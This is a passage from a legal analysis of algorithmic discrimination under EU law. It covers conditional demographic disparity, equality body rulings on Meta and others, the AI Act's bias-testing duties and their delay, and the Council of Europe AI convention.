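Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) is easiest to understand from a 1975 study by Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell of graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. The university had admitted 44 per cent of male applicants and 35 per cent of female applicants. Wachter and colleagues rework the public figures for six of its departments.

| Department | Women's share of those admitted (A) | Women's share of those rejected (D) |
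|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 6% |
| B | 5% | 4% |
| C | 63% | 66% |
| D | 49% | 47% |
| E | 64% | 68% |
| F | 52% | 47% |
| All six together | 32% | 46% |
| Average weighted by department size | 42% | 40% |

Taken together, the six departments show clear demographic disparity against women, though not negative dominance. Most of the gap arose because women tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. Department A admitted 64 per cent of its applicants and department F only 6 per cent, yet 108 women applied to A and 341 to F. One can allow for this by calculating women's shares in each department and then averaging them, weighting each department by its number of applicants. The disparity against women then disappears, and they have a slight advantage.

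The paper attributes the differences within departments to chance, but chance cannot explain the large difference in department A, where few women applied. That department admitted 89 of 108 women (82 per cent) and 512 of 825 men (62 per cent). If sex had made no difference, a gap that large would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Without department A, women make up 49 per cent of both the admitted and the rejected, so department A accounts for all of their apparent advantage. The women who applied there may have been better qualified, but a rejected man would have had good reason to ask whether they were.

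The argument for using an average is that anyone who searches through enough subgroups will find some gaps by chance. With only six departments that risk is small, and an average can hide the one department that treats people differently. Courts should ask for both the average and the results for each department.

### Who chooses the attribute

The result of a CDD calculation depends on the attribute chosen, as Benali's case shows. Suppose a court-appointed expert establishes the ethnic origin of the bank's 1,000 applicants and finds these results.

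| Applicants | Refused, Moroccan descent | Refused, others | D | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benali's district | 72 of 120 | 48 of 80 | 60% | 60% |
| Rest of the city | 12 of 80 | 108 of 720 | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 84 of 200 | 156 of 800 | 35% | 15% |

Overall, the bank refuses 42 per cent of applicants of Moroccan descent and 19.5 per cent of the others. The disparity disappears if the bank compares only people who live in the same area, because the deduction applies equally to everyone in the district. But Benali is challenging the deduction itself, and by comparing only neighbours the bank would be assuming that the deduction is acceptable.

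Income is a more difficult choice. A lender cannot sensibly ignore it, but people of Moroccan descent may earn less partly because employers have discriminated against them. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice of attribute to the courts, but admit that companies may be the only ones with the data and expertise to produce the statistics. In practice, the bank would therefore propose the attribute. A court could limit this advantage by accepting the figures for all applicants as enough to shift the burden of proof to the bank, which would then have to defend every attribute it wants to take into account.

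*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2021) distinguishes metrics that preserve existing bias from metrics that help to change it. A model that perfectly predicts the past decisions of prejudiced loan officers makes no errors for any group, so it passes every test that compares error rates. The paper argues that EU equality law aims to reduce existing inequality as well as to stop new discrimination, and that relying on a bias-preserving metric can itself give rise to prima facie discrimination. Conditional demographic disparity (CDD) compares outcomes instead of errors, but it can still preserve existing bias if the attribute it conditions on is badly chosen.

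*Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2023) makes the broader criticism that computer scientists and the Court of Justice both often leave their moral assumptions unstated. For example, anyone who says that income "explains" a gap in lending assumes that a bank may pass on inequalities from the labour market.

### The argument for direct discrimination

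Benali could avoid much of this if the refusal were direct discrimination, because the bank could not then use its business needs to justify it. Wachter and colleagues expected such cases to be rare, partly because the law specially protects sensitive data, though that protection does not cover sex or age. The Finnish lender Svea Ekonomi had openly used sex in its score, and Xenidis notes that the tribunal found direct discrimination on several grounds.

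Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth argue in *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023) that lawyers have been too quick to classify algorithmic bias as indirect discrimination. Some proxies are inseparable from a protected characteristic. Amazon abandoned a recruitment tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and treating someone worse for that word is hard to distinguish from treating her worse for her sex. A protected characteristic also influences the result when a model has learned from prejudiced decisions, even if the developer meant no harm.

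Most proxies track a protected characteristic much less closely than the word "women's" does. Two-fifths of the applicants from Benali's district are not of Moroccan descent, and after *Jyske Finans* a court may be unwilling to treat a postcode as ethnic origin. It is also hard to prove that prejudiced loan officers caused a particular deduction, since repayment records might also have produced it. If every model trained on biased decisions were held to discriminate directly, companies could no longer justify many systems that courts now assess for proportionality.

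The argument is strongest where the proxy is nearly exact or the claimant can show that the original decisions were prejudiced. If the bank's records reveal such prejudice, Benali should plead direct discrimination, with indirect discrimination as the alternative.

### Decisions on algorithms so far

Equality bodies, public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination, have made several of the main decisions. In February 2025, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on how Facebook chooses which users see job advertisements. Global Witness, a campaign group, had advertised real vacancies on the site in several countries. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men saw 90.9 per cent of the advertisements for jobs such as mechanic, and women saw 78.6 per cent of those for jobs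 such as preschool teacher.

Facebook's advertising algorithm learns from what users click on. Meta, Facebook's owner, accepted that the algorithm could use gender as data and did not refute the suggestion that this could reinforce stereotypes. The Institute found that Meta had failed to rebut the presumption of indirect sex discrimination. Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm (Dotto, 2025, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*). If the Institute had compared only men and women with similar click histories, the gap between them might have been much smaller, but those histories helped cause the gap.

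France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights watchdog, also found indirect sex discrimination in Facebook's job advertising that October. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither body's conclusion binds Meta as a court judgment would.

In 2023, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considered the case of Breeze, a dating app company that suspected its own algorithm of discriminating against dark-skinned users. *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case* (De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025) explains that the Institute thought the suspicion was justified and told the company to prevent such discrimination. The Institute also holds employers responsible when their recruitment software discriminates. By the same reasoning, Benali's bank could not defend itself by blaming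 its supplier.

In 2020, a court in Bologna gave one of the first judgments, against the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's ranking system penalised riders who cancelled a shift late, whatever the reason, which put strikers at a disadvantage. The company did not show the court how the algorithm worked, and this counted against it. In France, campaigners have challenged CNAF's risk scores before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, alleging discrimination based on sex, family status, age and disability. The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled yet on whether a scoring model breaches the equality directives.

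Legislators have been slow to adapt the rules. *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (Lorch and Streitbörger, 2026) criticises Germany's draft reform of its equality act for leaving out algorithmic discrimination. The paper describes a delivery service that locked a black driver out of his work account because its facial recognition software did not recognise him.

### What equality bodies can do for a victim

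Two directives strengthen these bodies, and member states had to implement both by 19 June 2026. Directive 2024/1500 deals with sex discrimination at work. Directive 2024/1499 deals with most of the other grounds and areas that the equality directives cover, and it applies to Benali's claim about a loan.

Benali can ask her national equality body for advice on the law and possible remedies. The body can also offer to help the two sides settle, and it can investigate. States must give equality bodies effective rights to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred, so the body may obtain figures that Benali could not demand herself under *Kelly* and *Meister*. After an investigation, it can issue an opinion or, where national law provides for it, a binding decision.

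If the case goes to court, the equality body can submit observations. Each state must also let it do at least one of the following: sue on a victim's behalf, join a case in the victim's support, or sue in its own name in the public interest. The power to sue in its own name would be especially useful against a scoring model, because most of the people the model harms will never find out. The Court of Justice allowed this in *Feryn* (2008), where a Belgian equality body sued an employer who had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, although no individual victim had come forward.

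An equality body can investigate only the systems it knows about. Xenidis found that public registers of automated systems are still underdeveloped, so these bodies rely heavily on complaints from people like Benali.

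## Preventing bias before a system is used: the AI Act and the Council of Europe convention

Equality law depends on someone noticing the harm, and by then a system may have scored thousands of people. The AI Act requires companies to look for bias in a high-risk AI system before they sell it. These duties do not yet apply to hiring and credit software.

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads CVs and ranks job applicants, and sells it to Benali's bank and a municipal hospital. The company is the provider, and the bank and hospital are deployers.

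### Whether the tool is high-risk

Under Article 6, an AI system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law regulates, such as a medical device, or because its use is listed in Annex III. The listed uses include filtering job applications and evaluating candidates.

A provider can avoid the strict rules if its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The exemption never covers profiling, which includes predicting how well someone will do a job, so the ranking tool cannot qualify. A provider that relies on the exemption must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final amendments only shortened the form.

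The European Commission was supposed to publish guidelines on these questions by February 2026. It published a draft in May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), but no final version appears to have followed by early December. The Commission describes the guidelines as non-binding, since only the Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

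### Examining the data

The company trained its tool on CVs from earlier clients to predict which applicants those clients had hired. The amended rules on such data, given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, require the provider to set out what it assumes the data measure. Here, the provider should acknowledge that past hiring decisions may be biased.

Points (f) and (g) of Article 10(2) require the provider to examine the data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to discrimination prohibited by EU law. The provider must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate these biases. For example, a provider might discover that its tool marks people down for career breaks, which are more common among women, and retrain it without that information.

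Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Under Article 10(4), the data must also suit the place and setting in which customers will use the system. For example, CVs from Danish technology firms would be poor data for a system that ranks nurses in Portugal.

Representative data can still be too thin for a bias test. If an ethnic minority makes up 5 per cent of applicants, a representative sample of 1,000 contains only 50 of them. Suppose the tool selects 15 of those 50, or 30 per cent, and 380 of the other 950, or 40 per cent. The margin of error for the smaller group, at the usual 95 per cent level, is

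1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.13

or 13 percentage points either way. The tool's true selection rate for the minority could therefore be anywhere from 17 to 43 per cent, and the ten-point gap may be chance. With 10,000 applicants, 500 of them from the minority, the margin would shrink to about 4 points and the same gap would be hard to dismiss.

### Who may use sensitive data to find bias

The company also has to know which applicants belong to the minority. It could guess from their names, but wrong guesses hide the disparity. In the table, guessing correctly identifies 40 of the 50 minority applicants but wrongly counts 95 of the other 950 as minority applicants.

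| How the company identifies the minority | Selected, minority | Selected, others | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants state their origin | 15 of 50 (30%) | 380 of 950 (40%) | 10 points |
| Software guesses from names | 50 of 135 (37%) | 345 of 865 (40%) | 3 points |

Ethnic origin is special-category data, so the company needs an exception to the GDPR's ban on processing it. The original AI Act contained one only for providers of high-risk systems. In July 2026, Regulation 2026/1744 replaced it with a wider exception, Article 4a of the Act. This also covers deployers of high-risk systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Article 4a already applies, so that providers can test for bias before the main duties begin.

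The processing must be strictly necessary for detecting and correcting bias, and is allowed only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice. Whoever holds the data must pseudonymise them, limit their reuse, control and document access, and keep them from other parties. They must also record why they needed the data, and delete them once the bias has been corrected or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. Deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, may use the exception only for biases likely to have the serious effects mentioned in Article 10, and it does not oblige them to look for such biases.

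These conditions would affect how the company tests for bias. It could submit identical CVs under Moroccan and Dutch names and compare the rankings, which requires no data on anyone's real ethnic origin. But this test would miss a disadvantage that comes from postcodes or schools, so the company would have a good argument for using real data on ethnic origin to detect it.

The ban on sharing is harder to apply, because the bank that has the applicants cannot simply send their ethnic origins to the company that has the model. It is also unclear whether an outside auditor working under contract counts as another party. Deleting the data could destroy evidence that a rejected applicant needs later, although the company may keep totals that identify nobody.

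In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities supported the aim of Article 4a but asked for the return of the strict necessity test, which the Commission's proposal had relaxed to simple necessity. For systems that are not high-risk, they also wanted the exception to apply only where bias could do sufficiently serious harm. The legislators restored strict necessity and limited the kinds of bias the exception covers. The authorities' worry remains reasonable, because ordinary AI systems far outnumber high-risk ones and every new file on people's ethnicity or health can leak.

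Even with a legal exception, the data may be hard to collect. Applicants may refuse to state their origin, especially to an employer they suspect of prejudice, and those who answer may differ from those who do not.

### How much bias is too much

If the company confirms the ten-point gap, it cannot determine from the Act whether the tool is acceptable. Article 10 sets no maximum disparity and names no metric, so the company could get different results depending on whether it measures selection rates, error rates or conditional demographic disparity. The Article refers to discrimination "prohibited under Union law", which courts assess case by case.

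Meding's *It's Complicated* (2025) examines how the Act combines legal non-discrimination rules with computer scientists' fairness concepts. It finds the requirements for input data and for monitoring outputs partly inconsistent, and recommends more specific methods for auditing and testing. A provider complies with Article 10 by examining its data and taking appropriate measures, but a rejected applicant can win an equality case however careful the provider was. The provider's records may help that applicant, particularly if they show that the provider knew of a gap in its data and sold the tool anyway.

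Technical standards are supposed to supply some of the missing detail. A harmonised standard is one that the Commission has requested and cited in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, authorities presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption concerns the AI Act and does not protect against a discrimination claim.

The planned standard on bias is prEN 18283. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards institute's entry for it, gives November 2026 as the planned date of the draft. The standard will cover bias in data and in the design of algorithms, including "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. That phrase needs care in the final text, because a court could find a disparity unlawful even if the company never specified it as unwanted.

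The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025), the two European organisations responsible, decided to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, and aimed to make the standards available by the end of 2026. As of October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on how providers manage quality.

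*Standardised bias?*, an article in *Internet Policy Review*, questions whether standards bodies can feasibly and legitimately settle matters of fundamental rights. Engineers can usefully standardise how to calculate a margin of error or document a data set, but deciding how large a disadvantage an ethnic minority must accept is a political and legal judgment. Companies also have more staff to send to technical committees than equality organisations do. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, took up a related complaint about how openly AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

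### Feedback loops, oversight and self-assessment

A tool can also create bias after its sale. Suppose the hospital interviews only the 20 applicants whom the tool ranks highest, and the company later trains the tool on the hospital's new hires. Applicants with low rankings are never hired, so the new data can't show that the tool ranked them too low, and the next version learns to rank applicants the same way. For systems that continue to learn in use, Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce this risk as far as possible. A model that stays fixed until the company retrains it may fall outside that rule, but Article 10 still covers the new training data.

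Article 14 requires the provider to design the tool so that people can understand its limits, disregard its ranking and stop it. The employer must assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training and authority. The article also identifies automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, as a risk. Given the results of the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the company should not count on recruiters to catch bias that its own tests missed.

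Before selling the tool, the provider must check that it meets the Act's requirements. For hiring, credit and most other uses in Annex III, Article 43 lets the provider do this without an outside inspector. The provider then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

Self-assessment is quicker, and Europe might not have enough qualified inspectors for every system. But it lets a company that has spent years on a product decide whether the remaining bias is acceptable, with no agreed threshold to limit that decision. Catching unacceptable bias therefore depends heavily on later checks by the national market surveillance authorities that enforce the Act. A provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower caps for smaller companies.

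Under Article 77, equality bodies can also request the provider's documentation from the market surveillance authority, which must obtain it from the company if necessary. Before the Act was amended, it let them request documentation directly from the company. The amended version preserves any direct powers they have under other laws, including the directives on equality bodies.

### Which deployers must assess the effect on rights

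Article 27 of the AI Act requires some deployers to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it may affect and how it could harm them. They must also plan for human oversight, complaints and what to do if the harm occurs. They must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results.

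The duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Other private companies must carry out an assessment only if they use AI to evaluate creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. So the municipal hospital must assess the CV-ranking tool. The bank uses the same tool for its own job applicants but has to assess only its credit-scoring software.

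This division is hard to justify from an applicant's point of view, since missing out on a job at a bank matters as much as missing out on one at a hospital. The bank must still tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them, and inform its staff and their representatives before using one at work. The GDPR already requires a data protection impact assessment for many systems of this kind, and a deployer can now reuse parts of it in the Article 27 assessment.

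Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that the Commission is consulting until 15 January 2027 on a template for the assessment. Deployers will have to use the template once it is final. A common format would make assessments easier to compare, but could encourage deployers to fill in boxes without testing anything.

### The delay

Regulation 2026/1744 moved the main high-risk duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, a year later than before. The European Union justified the delay by saying that the lack of standards and guidance and the late appointment of national authorities would have made compliance more expensive. Banks welcomed the extra time, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026).

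The argument for delay is strongest for requirements that depend on technical standards. It is much weaker for the duty to tell applicants that software is ranking them, because companies can do that without a standard. In their joint opinion, the data protection authorities expressed concern about how a delay would affect fundamental rights and asked the legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as those on transparency. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, makes the opposite criticism, arguing that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments merely postponed the problem.

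The rules for existing systems make the delay longer in practice. If the company sells its first copy of the CV tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change, but the bank's system has no such deadline. Companies therefore have a reason to sell early and then avoid redesigning a tool, even when a redesign would make it fairer. There may be important disputes over whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change.

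### What the Council of Europe convention requires

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Countries outside Europe can also join, and each party chooses the laws or other measures it uses to fulfil its obligations.

Article 10 of the Council of Europe convention requires each party to ensure that the development and use of AI respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as international and national law already define them. It therefore adds no new test for indirect discrimination. Parties also undertake to adopt measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. This goes further than preventing new discrimination, but parties are free to choose the measures.

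Article 14 covers remedies. Where an AI system can significantly affect human rights, the people affected should be able to get enough information to contest its use and decisions that substantially rely on it, and they should be able to complain to an authority. Article 15 adds procedural safeguards. If a Norwegian employment office used the CV tool, for example, Norway would have to give rejected applicants a workable way to challenge the result. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge", a problem these articles address.

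Article 16 of the Council of Europe convention requires parties to have measures for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks AI systems pose to human rights, before use where appropriate and repeatedly afterwards. The article contains nothing as specific as the AI Act's rules on training data.

### Private companies, security and enforcement

The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, Article 3 lets each party either apply the convention's principles and obligations or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". This was a compromise with governments, including the US government, that resisted binding rules for private business. According to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database, Norway chose to apply the convention to these companies,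 while Ukraine chose to use other measures.

Parties need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could invoke the security exception for software that screens travellers, where ethnic profiling is a serious risk.

The convention has no court of its own. Parties report to a conference of their representatives on what they have done to implement it, and settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. They must set up independent oversight at home, but a rejected job applicant cannot bring an international complaint under the treaty. The European Court of Human Rights could still consult the treaty when interpreting the rights that the Court enforces.

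### Ratification and the dispute over its value

The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The treaty takes effect three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, according to the Treaty Database, but only the EU had ratified it. No further ratification appears to have followed by early December, so the convention is not in force. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, at least three of the four missing ratifications must come from member states such as Norway, Switzerland or the United Kingdom.

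The EU declared at ratification that it would apply the convention to private companies by implementing the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. The declaration therefore adds little to the Act for Benali's bank, and the Act's relevant duties do not apply yet.

In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, criticised the draft convention as so general and declaratory that countries would apply it differently. The choice over private companies and the security exception support that criticism. The convention's defenders emphasise that it is the first binding international treaty on AI and that looser wording was needed to attract countries with very different laws. Their argument is stronger for countries without an AI Act than for the EU, where the treaty may be most useful for limiting later cuts to legal protections.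 Once it is in force, EU legislation will have to respect it, so legislators could not simply abolish remedies for people harmed by AI.

The Council of Europe's modernised data protection treaty, Convention 108+, is more precise about automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing without having their views taken into account, and the right to learn the reasoning behind the processing.
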